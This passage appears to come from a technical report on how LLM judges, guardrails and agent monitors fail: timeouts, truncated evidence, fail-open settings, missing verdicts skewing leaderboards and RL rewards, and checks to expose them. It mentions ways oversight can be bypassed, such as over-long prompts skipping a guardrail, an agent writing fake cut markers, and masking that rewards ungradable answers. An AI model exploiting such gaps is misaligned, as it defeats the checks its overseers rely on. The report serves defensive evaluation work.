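- **The answer is too long for the judge.** The limit belongs to the grader, but the tested model wrote the answer. Excluding the run would let the longest answers escape grading.
- **The judge fails on a single criterion.** The judge grades each criterion separately, and a task has 13.7 on average. If 1% of these calls failed independently, about 13% of runs would lack at least one verdict.

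In the last case, excluding the whole run would discard a dozen or so good verdicts because one call failed. Counting the criterion as unmet would penalize the model for the judge's failure. Leaving out only that criterion seems fairest, but two attempts at the same task would then be graded on slightly different criteria.

Before seeing the scores, a team should decide when a failed or timed-out grading call counts against the model being graded. Otherwise it can too easily blame the service for a favored model's failures but not for a rival's.

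### How long live checks take

A guardrail is a monitor that checks a user's request or a model's response before letting it through. The fastest take a small fraction of a second. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system that aims to finish 90% of checks within 100 milliseconds. Its median time was 19 to 25 milliseconds at loads of 5 to 50 requests a second. It outputs a single token, "allow" or "block", and reuses its earlier processing of the fixed instructions.

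The guardrail rejects prompts above a length limit before the model runs, which affects 2.1% of production traffic. This saves time but leaves the contents of those prompts unchecked. If the application treats a rejection as a block, it stops harmless long prompts too. If it lets rejected prompts through, anyone can avoid the check by writing a long enough prompt.

Checks take much longer when the model writes out its reasoning. In *RealGuard* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter guardrail that does this took 792 milliseconds per check. The paper's own model of the same size, which reasons without writing out the steps, took 57 milliseconds and was slightly more accurate at recognizing harmful requests.

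*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) reports average response times from 0.04 seconds for a small classifier to 8.9 seconds for a large language model told to reason. GPT-4o took 1.0 second with a short prompt and 4.8 seconds when asked to reason. Asking for reasoning raised its F1 from 0.940 to 0.964 on one set of harmful requests and from 0.819 to 0.922 on another. The researchers work for a company that sells guardrails, and the models are old, so the exact times matter less than the difference between a quick answer and a reasoned one.

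An average or median is a poor guide to setting a deadline. In one version, the guardrail in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) took a median of 41 milliseconds, but one request in a hundred took more than 326. With a deadline of 326 milliseconds, 1% of checks would time out. If those timeouts were independent, 87% of agent sessions with 200 checked actions would have at least one, so the software would routinely use its failure policy.

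*An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) reports that 95% of checks finished within 118 milliseconds, below a safety limit of 150 milliseconds. That figure doesn't show how many of the remaining 5% went over the limit.

A slow monitor can also lower an agent's score in an evaluation, even if it approves every action. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes two time limits for a task in Inspect. Time spent waiting for a person or a model to approve an action counts toward the limit on total time but not the limit on working time. When an agent reaches either limit, Inspect scores its unfinished work, nearly always as incorrect.

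### Failing open or failing closed

When a check fails or arrives late, the simplest policies are to let the action proceed (fail open) or block it (fail closed). A rough comparison of their costs is:

```
expected cost of failing open   = p × H
expected cost of failing closed = (1 − p) × D
```

When a grading call fails, software can fail open, which lets the unchecked action run, or fail closed, which blocks it. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and blocking a harmless one costs $2 in lost time. If the harm would cost $1,000, failing open costs an average of 10 cents per action and failing closed costs about $2. If the harm would cost $1 million, failing open costs an average of $100 per action. An operator might therefore fail open for actions that can do little damage and fail closed for deletions and payments.

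The value of p should come from actions whose checks failed, because those actions may differ from others. Long and complicated inputs take longer to check, so they are more likely to time out, and they may also be more likely to contain something harmful.

Some software fails closed, meaning it blocks an action when the check on that action fails, unless the operator changes the setting. Assay, an open-source tool that checks agents' actions against written policies, does this when the check fails because of a network timeout, malformed data or an unexpected error in its own code, according to its *Error Handling & Fail-Safe Configuration*.

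Other software fails open by accident. In Inspect, a person or program that reviews an agent's tool call can approve, reject or modify it. Before version 0.3.278, released on October 9, 2026, a reviewer could choose "modify" without supplying a modified call, and Inspect would run the original. It now rejects the call. The previous version had closed another gap, which let the model's provider run tools on remote servers without the approval the team's policy required. A team can look for gaps like these by disconnecting its monitor, or making it return incomplete replies, then checking whether the agent's actions still run.

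Many applications rely on a filter that their model provider runs. Microsoft's filter for models on Azure, for example, passes both the prompt and the model's reply through several classifiers. The provider also decides what happens when the filter fails, so the application's developer needs to know whether an unchecked reply would arrive as an error, with a warning, or as ordinary text.

### Waiting, asking a person, or allowing less

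An operator can also choose a policy between failing open and failing closed. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes one for robots that use a language model to plan their actions. The operator first signs a mission that lists what the robot may do, and AuthGuard-R checks each action against it before the robot acts. The check uses fixed rules rather than a language model, but a model-based monitor needs a failure policy for the same reasons.

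AuthGuard-R fails closed for ordinary actions, which means it rejects an action if the mission has expired, a required field is missing, its information about the robot is out of date, or the checking code itself hits an error. It returns a reason for the rejection and can request clarification or a newly signed mission. The design puts the checker on the only path to the motors so that the robot's controller never carries out the language model's plan directly when the checker has crashed.

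If a robot is moving or gripping something, blocking every action could be dangerous. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore allow a few emergency actions that the operator approves in advance. The robot may stop moving, release a dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or ask a person for help. A separate policy sets narrow conditions for each action, so that an outage doesn't give the robot general permission to act.

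Chepuri and Srivastava ran 240 live trials to test whether attackers could get unauthorized actions past the checker. They did not test outages, so the trials don't show how well the failure policy would work.

Asking a person is useful when software lacks the information it needs to make a decision. In one of Chepuri and Srivastava's examples, a hospital robot has to deliver medicine to Station 101 but sees a sign redirecting packages to Station 103. The sign may be genuine, but the robot has no authority to change the destination. It can stop and ask the operator, who can sign a new mission if the redirection is correct.

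The main drawback is delay. Chepuri and Srivastava note that waiting for a supervisor may take far longer than the computation. They reserve extra approvals for riskier actions, so a robot needs only the operator's approval to move through a public corridor but may also need a supervisor's to enter a restricted area. For the riskiest actions, the approval covers one action in one situation and expires after a set time, which prevents the robot from using an old approval after circumstances have changed.

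Software can also defer an action until the monitor is available again. A coding agent could put a file deletion on hold and continue with work that doesn't depend on it. Someone else may edit the file before the monitor responds, so the monitor should check the action against the current state. Deferring works better for short outages than for long ones. An agent that proposes ten actions a minute would build up 200 unchecked actions in 20 minutes, or stop much earlier because its next step depends on one of them.

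Allowing only reversible actions keeps more of the work going. The operator has to decide in advance which actions count as reversible, because no monitor can judge them during an outage. Reading a file changes nothing on the computer, but if the agent sends the file's contents to an outside server, it can't take them back. An edit is easy to undo if the software keeps earlier versions, but deleting the only backup is hard to undo.

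Software can make more actions reversible by changing how the agent carries them out. In the first section's example, the agent overwrote a protected file. If the monitor had missed its deadline, the software could have let the agent edit a copy and kept the original unchanged until the monitor gave its verdict.

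## How missing grades change scores, rankings and training

An evaluation that loses 5% of its verdicts may still report an accurate pass rate, or it may rank two models in the wrong order. The outcome depends on which items lost their verdicts and on what the software recorded instead. In training, a missing verdict can also change what the model learns.

### When the gaps are random

Statisticians call data missing at random if the chance that a value is missing depends only on things the researchers recorded. Suppose a judge fails on a fifth of long answers and no short ones, and fails equally often on right and wrong answers of the same length. Its verdicts are missing at random, despite the pattern, because the team knows each answer's length and can correct for it.

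Grades are missing not at random if the chance that a grade is missing still depends on its value after correcting for observed factors such as answer length. This would happen if the judge ran out of tokens more often on wrong answers than on right answers of the same length.

Suppose a test has 500 short answers, 450 of them correct, and 500 long answers, 250 of them correct, so the true pass rate is 70%. The judge grades perfectly but loses its verdicts on 100 long answers. The team drops those answers, then tries to correct the result by giving short and long answers equal weight.

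| Long answers that lose their verdicts | Pass rate after dropping them | Pass rate after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 50 correct and 50 wrong | 72.2% | 70.0% |
| 100 wrong | 77.8% | 76.3% |

Reweighting removes the whole error when the gaps are random within each length, but very little of it when only wrong answers are missing.

Grades lost to grader failures are usually missing not at random, because graders tend to run out of tokens or time on hard items, which the tested model is also more likely to get wrong. Teams usually record length, but they rarely have a good measure of difficulty.

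The error from dropping items is:

```
error = share missing × (pass rate of graded items − pass rate of missing items)
```

If 5% of verdicts are missing, and 80% of the graded items pass but only 40% of the missing ones would have, the reported pass rate is 2 points too high. The team can't calculate this error from its results because it doesn't know how many of the missing items would have passed.

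### Gaps that returned on a rerun

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) tested five judges on feedback that two small models had written for dental hygiene students. Each judge was supposed to give 8,400 scores, rating 1,200 responses on seven measures. Gemma-4-31B-it failed to give 137 of these scores, or 1.6%. The missing scores affected 125 responses, so keeping only fully scored responses would have discarded 10.4% of the 1,200.

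The missing scores were concentrated in longer prompts. Of the 137, 107 were for correctness or completeness, the two measures for which the judge also received a reference answer. DeShong and colleagues reran the missing items at temperature zero and got the same gaps, so retrying the calls would not have helped.

The missing scores were also unevenly split between the two models under test. Another judge, Qwen3.8-27B, had 25 missing scores for instruction following, and 19 of them were for responses from Qwen3-8B, which wrote only half of the responses. Thirty-five Qwen3-8B responses had run to the output limit, most of which ended in repeated or unrelated text. Gemma gave no completeness score for 5 of these 35 (14%), compared with 4% of all responses.

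DeShong and colleagues compared judges only on responses that all five had scored, rather than filling in the missing scores. This left 378 of 400 responses for correctness in the main comparison. They note that the results therefore describe only the responses that every judge could score. No dental expert has graded the responses, so nobody knows whether the missing scores would have been high or low.

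### Best and worst cases

A team can still work out how much the missing verdicts could matter. Suppose a judge passes P of N items and gives no verdict on M. If it had graded everything, it would have passed some number x of the missing items, and x must lie between 0 and M. The pass rate would have been (P + x)/N, so its limits are:

```
lowest  = passes / N
highest = (passes + missing) / N
```

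The range is valid regardless of why verdicts are missing. Its width is the share of missing items, so a test with 95% coverage has a range 5 percentage points wide.

In a made-up comparison, models A and B each answer 1,000 items. A has 750 passes and 40 missing verdicts, while B has 710 passes and 120 missing verdicts.

| | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop missing items | 78.1% | 80.7% | B |
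| Count missing items as failures | 75.0% | 71.0% | A |
| Worst-case range | 75.0% to 79.0% | 71.0% to 83.0% | Undecided |

As the previous section described, some common evaluation libraries use the first rule and others use the second, so a team could reverse this ranking by switching libraries.

The ranges overlap, so the verdicts alone don't show which model is better. Assuming the missing items would pass at the same rate for both models, B leads only if that rate is above 50%. Dropping the missing items puts B ahead because it is equivalent to assuming that about 80% of them would pass.

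The team could also grade B's 120 missing items by hand. If fewer than 40 pass, B scores below A's lowest possible score, and if more than 80 pass, B scores above A's highest. The team would need to grade A's missing items too only if 40 to 80 of B's pass.

These limits account only for the missing verdicts. Some verdicts may also be wrong, and a different sample of 1,000 items could have given a different score, so the full range of uncertainty is wider.

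How missing results are recorded can also make little difference. Masters and colleagues compared two coding agents that used the same GPT-4o model on 500 software tasks. SWE-agent submitted no code on 50 tasks and Agentless on 4. Agentless led by 15.6 points when missing submissions counted as failures and by 13.3 points when they were left out. The agents caused the missing submissions, so counting them as failures is reasonable.

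### An agent that was graded half the time

In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found a case where missing grades created almost all of the difference between two systems. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) had tested nine models on an airline customer-service benchmark with two scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools and decides when it stops. The Tool-Calling scaffold was written for this benchmark, and the Generalist scaffold was built for any task. On the 41 tasks that involved the airline's database, Generalist scored 13 points lower overall than Tool-Calling.

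The benchmark grades an episode only if it ends in a recognized way, such as a transfer to a human agent. Generalist often sent the customer a closing message and stopped, which did not trigger the grader. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of Generalist's, and the software recorded the ungraded episodes as failures.

Liu replayed the saved actions from the ungraded episodes and applied the benchmark's own rule. The Generalist scaffold's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which closed the gap with the Tool-Calling scaffold. Across 27 runs of the two scaffolds, 48 of the 351 pairwise orderings reversed.

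Worst-case limits would have exposed the problem. About half of Generalist's episodes were ungraded, so its score could have been anywhere from 0.30 to almost 0.80, and Tool-Calling's score of about 0.43 was well inside that range.

Most of Generalist's gain came from tasks that only required looking up information. The benchmark passes those tasks if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that did nothing could pass some of them. On tasks that required changing the database, the gain was smaller (0.28 to 0.33), but every newly passed episode contained the required change.

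The grader in this case was ordinary code, but a model-based judge that starts only after a recognized ending would miss the same episodes.

Liu found three other errors in HAL and tau2-bench, none of which produced an error message in the scores:

| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| HAL counted some model calls twice when it added up costs | Costs were exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46 |
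| HAL's records listed the grader's actions as the agent's | This affected 68% of 2,334 airline records |
| tau2-bench applied newer grading code to old runs | An announced fix moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth, and a bug lowered four scores by 59 to 82 points |

Liu found all four errors by recomputing published figures from the public logs, without running any agent. HAL's maintainers confirmed the three on their leaderboard within five weeks. The airline page now labels Generalist's scores as lower bounds, since counting missing grades as failures can only lower a score. The archived numbers have not changed.

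### Comparing only complete items

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) never fills in a missing verdict. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts under eight sets of instructions, judging each pair twice with the answers in opposite orders. If either of GPT-4.1's replies contained no readable verdict, Yorke removed the prompt from every comparison involving that set of instructions.

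This rule makes comparisons fairer in one respect, because both sides always use the same prompts. But it can discard a lot of data, since one failed call removes a whole prompt. Yorke's main experiment used 34 calls per prompt, from 17 runs with two orders each. If 1% of calls had failed independently, only 71% of prompts would have been complete in every run. Only 4 of the 17,000 calls actually returned no verdict, and 496 prompts remained.

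An earlier round had more gaps. Of 9,996 replies, 24 contained no verdict, and 18 of these came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Eight of the 18 reached the 16,000-token limit, four ended in several hundred thousand characters of blank space, and six were of normal length but lacked a verdict label. Together they removed 15 prompts.

Yorke checked the 15 prompts and found that they were similar to the others in the relative length and formatting of the answers, and were spread across both subjects and all three outcomes under GPT-4.1. This makes a strong bias less likely, but it can't show what Gemini's missing verdicts would have been. With 3% of prompts missing, Gemini's average score could vary by up to 3 points depending on those verdicts, while the measured difference from GPT-4.1 was 0.18 points.

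Individual verdicts were unreliable despite high coverage. When Yorke reran GPT-4.1 with the same instructions, the average score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts.

### Judge errors that depend on the trajectory

A judge can also distort a ranking without missing a single verdict, if it makes more mistakes on some kinds of work than on others. Teams often try to correct for a judge's mistakes by measuring two rates on a hand-labeled sample. Sensitivity, s, is the share of successful runs that the judge passes. Specificity, t, is the share of failed runs that it fails. If the judge passes a share p of an agent's runs, the corrected success rate is:

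```
corrected rate = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)
```

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, show that this correction can fail when a team uses the same s and t for every agent. Suppose the team measured s = 0.8 and t = 0.9. Agent A produces long trajectories, on which the judge's sensitivity is only 0.6, and agent B produces short ones, on which it is 0.8. (The figures are invented.)

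| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 50% |
| Share the judge passes | 40% | 45% |
| Corrected rate | 43% | 50% |

Agent A is better by 10 points, but the corrected scores put agent B ahead by 7. The order reverses whenever the difference between the two agents' correction errors favors the weaker agent and is larger than the true gap. Taking a majority vote over several judge calls can increase the error, because if the judge is usually wrong on a trajectory, the majority is wrong even more often.

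Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which three judges of web agents had sensitivities between 0.84 and 0.88 on the shortest third of trajectories, and between 0.18 and 0.48 on a group made up of long trajectories and those that had hit a cap. They did not rerun that analysis, and it doesn't show that length itself caused the drop. Their own results come mainly from simulations. In one, a benchmark of four agents, the usual correction was off by up to 24.5 points and never recovered the full ranking in 250 attempts.

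Their preferred remedy is to have people label a random sample of each agent's runs. The calculation starts with a predicted result for every run. For each labeled run, it then adds the difference between the human label and the prediction, divided by the probability that the run was chosen for labeling. In the simulated benchmark, this kept the average error for each agent below 0.3 points. Most runs still have no human label, but those labels are missing at random because the team randomly chose which runs to label.

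If the labeled sample contains no runs of a certain kind, Ameur and colleagues give a range with the same form as the worst-case limits for missing verdicts. In one example, 20% of an agent's runs were of a kind missing from the sample. The range for the agent's success rate was 0.445 to 0.645, and the true rate was 0.525. An estimate that assumed the judge was as accurate on long runs as on short ones was 0.431, below the range.

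They then rank one agent above another only if its lowest possible score exceeds the other's highest. Under this rule, models A and B in the 1,000-item example could each be first or second.

### A timeout as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a common method called GRPO has the model write several responses to the same prompt and scores each one. Training then makes above-average responses more likely and below-average responses less likely. The size of the push depends on the advantage:

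```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct and should get a reward of 1, but two grading calls time out and the software records them as 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The two responses whose grading timed out get an advantage of −1.73, and the other six get +0.58. Training therefore makes those two correct responses less likely. If grading times out mostly on long responses, the model learns to write shorter ones, whether or not they are better.

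Masking leaves the ungraded responses out of the calculation. The six remaining rewards are all 1, so every advantage is 0, and the group produces no update from the task reward.

Some programs divide by N − 1 when they calculate the standard deviation, which changes the advantages to −1.62 and +0.54. The penalty for each timeout is also larger when timeouts are rarer. If only one of eight correct responses timed out, its advantage would be −2.65 when dividing by N.

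Replacing a missing reward with the group's average might seem harmless, but it exaggerates the other advantages. Consider a group with four correct responses, two wrong ones and two timeouts:

| How the software treats a timeout | Correct responses | Wrong responses | Timed-out responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Average of the graded responses | +0.82 | −1.63 | 0 |
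| Masked | +0.71 | −1.41 | 0 |

Replacing missing grades with the group average leaves the group mean unchanged but reduces the spread, so each graded response gets an advantage about 15% larger than it would with masking. Giving timeouts a reward of 0 treats them exactly like wrong answers.

Training libraries also differ in how they handle missing grades. According to Masters and colleagues, Verifiers turns an error in the reward code into a reward of 0, while TRL marks a missing reward as "not a number" before it calculates advantages.

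### Masking in two training projects

*Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of masking to train iCoder-27B, which writes hardware designs and programs for graphics chips. An AI coding agent ran most of the project. The rewards came from compiling and running the model's code, so a compiler crash, a simulator timeout or a dropped connection could leave a response without a verdict. In one case, the test program tried to open a missing file before it reached the model's design.

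The software retries such a failure and, if there is still no verdict, records a reward of −1. Real rewards run from 0 to 1, so −1 marks the response as unjudged. The training code then excludes the response from the group's mean and standard deviation, and from the count it uses to average the update. A group with fewer than two judged responses contributes nothing to the update.

Only failures on a fixed list get this treatment, and the software attributes all others to the model's code. Training also stops if too many responses go unjudged, so a broken service can't remove most of the data unnoticed.

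The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes masking for a model that turns business problems into code for a mathematical solver. A correct result earns 1, a wrong number earns 0, and code that fails in other ways earns −0.1 or −0.15. The training software masks responses that:

- keep the solver running for more than 120 seconds
- exceed the solver's size limits, even after a retry with another solver
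- use expressions that the backup solver doesn't support
- reach the model's own output limit

The researchers trained versions with and without masking and tested both on 93 hard problems. Masking raised average accuracy on a single attempt from 34.40% to 35.89%. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 49.46% to 51.61%, a difference of two problems. The gains are small enough to be due to chance, but they fit the argument that a timeout shouldn't count as a wrong answer.

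None of the masked failures in either project came from a model-based grader. In iCoder they came from compilers, simulators, graphics chips and other services, and in *SLAI T-Rex-V2* from solvers and the trained model's own output limit. The arithmetic is the same for an LLM judge, because the training code receives only a number. But a judge reads the whole response, so the response's length and wording may affect whether the judge finishes, giving the trained model more influence over when grading fails.

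### What masking can hide

Masking can favor responses that the grader can't handle. In the mixed group above, a wrong response gets −1.41 and a timed-out response gets 0. Training penalizes gradable wrong answers but not ungradable ones, so over many updates the model could drift toward answers too long or tangled to grade.

The incentive would be strongest where the ungradable responses are mostly wrong. In iCoder's training, the mean reward fell from about 0.27 for the shortest responses to 0.02 for those near the length limit. If a judge had been unable to read the longest responses, masking would have removed the penalty from responses that were almost all failures.

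The results in *SLAI T-Rex-V2* did not show this drift, although training masked responses that reached the output limit. When the researchers switched the model to longer reasoning, 27.7% of its validation responses reached the limit before the reasoning finished. By the checkpoint they selected, only 7.3% had unfinished reasoning.

It can also be unclear whether the model caused a failure that the software masks. A solver may time out because the machine is overloaded or because the model wrote a needlessly slow formulation. If the software masks both kinds of timeout, training doesn't encourage the model to write faster formulations. iCoder's fixed list has the opposite weakness, since an infrastructure fault that nobody anticipated counts against the model.

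Some tasks can drop out of training. Suppose a judge fails on 80% of responses to the longest tasks, independently for each response. About half of the groups of eight responses to those tasks would then have at most one verdict and contribute nothing to training. The average reward could still look good because it would come mostly from shorter tasks. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem in iCoder's validation data, where a limit on prompt length had silently removed more than two-thirds of the tasks from one benchmark, so the reported score covered only the shortest ones.

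Masking works only if the software detects that a verdict is missing. If a parser picks up a stray "GRADE: C" from a judge's cut-off reply, the response being graded gets a full reward. In a group where the other seven responses are correctly marked as wrong, the false pass has an advantage of +2.65, so training strongly reinforces a response that the judge never finished grading.

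## Designs that make a degraded verdict visible

Masking, unscored labels and worst-case ranges help only if the software can detect which verdicts are missing or groundless. A stop reason can reveal a reply that ran out of tokens, and a token count can reveal a transcript that lost its opening, but neither detects both problems, so a team needs several checks. The seven below follow the order of a grading call and end with tests of the grader and a second opinion on doubtful items.

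| Step | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Count tokens and mark cuts | Text that the team's own software removed | Text lost before the count | Experiments on marked gaps |
| 2. Embed codes in the evidence | Text lost at any later point | Short cuts between codes, and poor reading | Reasoning |
| 3. Store the details of each call | Cut-off replies, timeouts and retries | A bad verdict in a finished reply | Reasoning, plus studies where a thin record left a doubt |
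| 4. Remove decisive evidence on purpose | Verdicts given without grounds | Errors on complete evidence | Experiments |
| 5. Regrade at four times the budget | Verdicts that depend on the budget | Errors that both budgets share | Reasoning |
| 6. Run known-answer checks | Failures on the kinds of work tested | Failures on other kinds | Probability theory |
| 7. Escalate doubtful cases | Errors on which quick runs disagree | Errors on which they agree | Experiments on math |

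Steps marked "reasoning" rest on an argument, without measurements on graders behind it.

### Counting tokens and marking cuts

The software should count tokens the way the grader's own model does, because models split text differently. It can then work out how much evidence fits:

```
room for evidence = context window − instructions − notices about cuts − reserve for the reply
```

Suppose the judge from the first section has a 64,000-token window for both its input and its reply. The instructions take 2,000 tokens, and the team reserves 4,000 for reasoning and a verdict. That leaves 58,000 for the notices and a 90,000-token transcript, so the software has to cut more than a third of the transcript. The team could limit the share that may be cut to, for example, 20%, and have the software send any transcript that exceeds the limit to a grader with a larger window or leave it unscored.

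At 50 tokens a second, a reply of 4,000 tokens takes 80 seconds, so the 30-second deadline would have to rise too.

Every cut to a transcript needs a marker, even if the cut is short. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models can tell what someone has removed from a document, and found that they did worse when less was missing. According to Fox and colleagues' summary, models that had both the original and the edited version found inserted text with an F1 of 86% to 99.5%, but scored far lower on removed text. Placeholders at the gaps improved detection substantially. Fox and colleagues couldn't use placeholders on clinical notes because nobody knows in advance where a note has a gap, but software that trims a transcript can insert them wherever it cuts.

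A marker can describe the text that was removed. For the coding session, it might read "28,000 tokens removed here: steps 1 to 37, including 9 file edits." Ordinary code can count the edits, and from the count the judge can infer that the missing part could contain a forbidden edit. The judge's instructions should repeat the list of cuts, since an agent could write a fake marker into its own output.

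Many services report how many input tokens they processed. If that number is clearly lower than the grading software's own count, something, such as OpenAI's "auto" truncation setting, removed text after the software counted it. Comparing the two numbers won't detect text lost before the count, as when a logging program saves only the first 800 characters of each tool result.

### Codes for the grader to copy back

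Another way to check whether the whole record reached the grader is to place random codes in it, such as "K7QF", and ask the grader to list every code it finds before giving its verdict. A missing code suggests that the text around it is missing too.

A single code at the end of the transcript is not enough to show that the grader received the whole transcript. If the software keeps only the tail, or keeps both ends and drops the middle, the code is still there, so the grader returns it and the record looks complete.

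Suppose the software instead puts ten codes in the 90,000-token transcript, one at the start and one every 10,000 tokens through to the end. Any continuous cut of 10,000 tokens or more removes at least one. If the first 28,000 tokens disappear, the grader returns seven codes, and the missing three show where the gap is. Shorter cuts can fall between codes. A cut of 2,000 tokens at a random place has a 20% chance of removing one, and a cut the size of the 504 characters missing from the order record on tau2-bench would have about a 1% chance. If the software caps tool results, each long result needs its own code at the end.

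The codes should be new for each call and follow no pattern, because a grader that finds the first, second and fourth codes in a pattern can guess the third. With four characters drawn from a set of 32, a random guess has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right. The software should also search the final prompt for all ten codes before sending it. This check needs no model, and it distinguishes text cut by the team's own software from text lost later.

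A code may be absent from the grader's output because text was missing from its input or because the grader failed to copy the code. Hong and colleagues found that models make more copying mistakes on longer inputs. The team can tell which happened by comparing the token counts.

A full set of codes doesn't prove that the grader understood the record, because finding an odd string is much easier than connecting a file edit at token 12,000 with a rule in the instructions. Martin and Roger's monitors received every token of the long transcripts and still missed harmful commands.

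Even a verdict that quotes a real source may rest on irrelevant evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which some models propose quotations for or against a claim, code checks that each quotation exists, and another model judges what it shows. When the researchers replaced the relevant evidence with passages written for other claims, one version still issued verdicts on 38 of 300 claims, each with a genuine quotation. It rejected the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals by quoting a passage about a prank website called React 365.

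### What to store with the verdict

After the call, the software should save enough to show how the verdict came about. A record for the coding session might look like this (the values are invented):

```
verdict:                  none (reply cut off)
grade found by parser:    C
stop reason:              max_tokens
output tokens:            1,000 of 1,000
reasoning closed early:   no
evidence removed:         28,000 of 90,000 tokens
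codes returned:           7 of 10
latency:                  27 of 30 seconds
retries:                  0
full reply:               saved
```

The parser found a C, but the software rejected it because the reply had reached its limit. The software should reject every such reply, even when the grade looks plausible. The team can regrade the rejected items with a higher limit.

The line about closed reasoning is there because the stop reason usually looks normal when software ends the grader's thinking early.

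Recording latency is useful even for calls that succeed. If many verdicts arrive in the last two seconds before the deadline, a small slowdown at the service will cause timeouts.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better. Accuracy rose by up to 31.7 points between the first round and the final decision. But whenever the parser couldn't read a first-round reply, the software recorded a vote for answer A. If a weak judge often gave unreadable replies at first and readable ones later, accuracy could have risen without any benefit from the debate. The software saved neither the replies nor which ones had failed to parse, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the debate from that of fewer parsing failures.

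Shah and colleagues saved every raw reply in their study of incomplete records, so they could rescore all of them before publication, and every stored score matched. When one judge's JSON reply was cut off, the software retried without the JSON setting. It logged that this had happened but not for which items.

A retry can also bias the results if its trigger depends on the reply. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu allowed one retry per request, and only after a connection or server error. An unreadable or unwelcome verdict never triggered a retry, so retrying couldn't favor one verdict over another. Of 1,140 requests, 21 needed a retry, and all 21 then succeeded.

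A test of grading logs should confirm that each field has a value, especially on calls that failed, and not only that a record exists. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) contains 64 synthetic cases with deliberately degraded records of agents' decisions. Rules that only checked for the presence of a trace wrongly treated the evidence as sufficient in 75% of the cases. None of the scorers was a language model, but the same mistake is easy to make with grading logs.

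### Testing the "insufficient evidence" label

A grader may not use the "insufficient evidence" label even when it is offered. A team can test this directly by taking items where it knows which passage decides the verdict, removing that passage, and grading both versions. The grader should give a verdict on the intact version and answer "insufficient evidence" on the other.

Pavlíček and colleagues ran this test on 300 factual claims. In one condition, the judge received the evidence that fact-checkers had collected, mixed with unrelated passages. In the other, it received the same number of passages, all unrelated, so that it couldn't tell from a shorter input that the evidence had been removed. In the table, a claim counts as decided if the judge called it supported, refuted or conflicting.

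| Judge | Decided with the evidence | Share of those correct | Decided without the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 203 of 300 | 75% | 43 of 300 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 146 of 300 | 81% | 21 of 300 |

The 27B judge gave fewer verdicts than the 9B judge without evidence, but it also declined far more often when it had the evidence, including on 59 of the 105 claims that the evidence supported. Removing the evidence lowered the share of claims that the 9B judge decided by 53 percentage points and the share that the 27B judge decided by 42, so the smaller judge responded more to whether it had the evidence. A team should always report how often a grader decides both with and without the evidence, because a grader that declines everything would pass a test that included only claims with the evidence removed.

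Both judges ran without reasoning and in a compressed form, so stronger graders may do better. Of the verdicts, 27 of the 43 and 17 of the 21 matched the correct label, perhaps because an unrelated passage helped or because the model knew the answer from training. Using private transcripts with invented details prevents the model from knowing the answer in advance.

Removing a fact completely is hard. In the clinical notes that Fox and colleagues built, 32% of the facts they mapped appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts at complete removal passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact remained elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. In a coding transcript, an overwritten file may reappear in a later file listing or test result.

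The team should mark the cut in any version with text removed. Deleting the agent's only violation without a marker leaves an ordinary clean session, and no grader could tell that anything is missing. An unmarked version is a fair test only if the remaining text shows the gap, for example by mentioning an approval that appears nowhere in the session.

### Comparing two budgets

To find out whether the reasoning budget affects verdicts, a team can regrade a random sample with four times as many reasoning tokens and count the verdicts that change. It also has to raise the output limit and the deadline so that neither cuts off the longer reasoning.

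Some verdicts would have changed anyway. Ayyagari reran judges at temperature zero with nothing altered, and between 0.13% and 9.7% of individual verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and benchmark. For Pavlíček and colleagues' 9B judge, a vote over five readings with the passages in different orders changed whether the result was correct on 8% of claims. The team therefore also needs to regrade the sample at the original budget:

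```
effect of budget ≈ share changed at 4× budget − share changed at 1× budget
```

If 24 of 200 verdicts (12%) change at four times the budget and 10 (5%) change on a plain rerun, the budget accounts for roughly 7 points of disagreement. The 12% alone has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so a sample of 20 or 30 items would reveal only a very large effect.

Disagreement doesn't show which verdict is right, and most of the larger judges in SLMJury did slightly worse with more room to reason, so someone should check the changed items by hand. In this example, that means checking 24 items instead of 200.

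Low disagreement can also mean that both budgets are too small to help, as 32 and 128 tokens were in Li and Wagle's test. A team can check for this by grading a few dozen of the items with the largest budget the service allows.

### Why 299 known-answer checks

A known-answer check is an item whose correct verdict the team already knows, such as a transcript with a planted violation. The number of checks depends on how rare a failure the team wants to find. If the grader fails on a share p of items and the checks are independent, then:

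```
chance of no failures in n checks = (1 − p)^n
```

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the chance of seeing none must be 5% or less. With a failure rate of 1%:

```
0.99^n ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1
```

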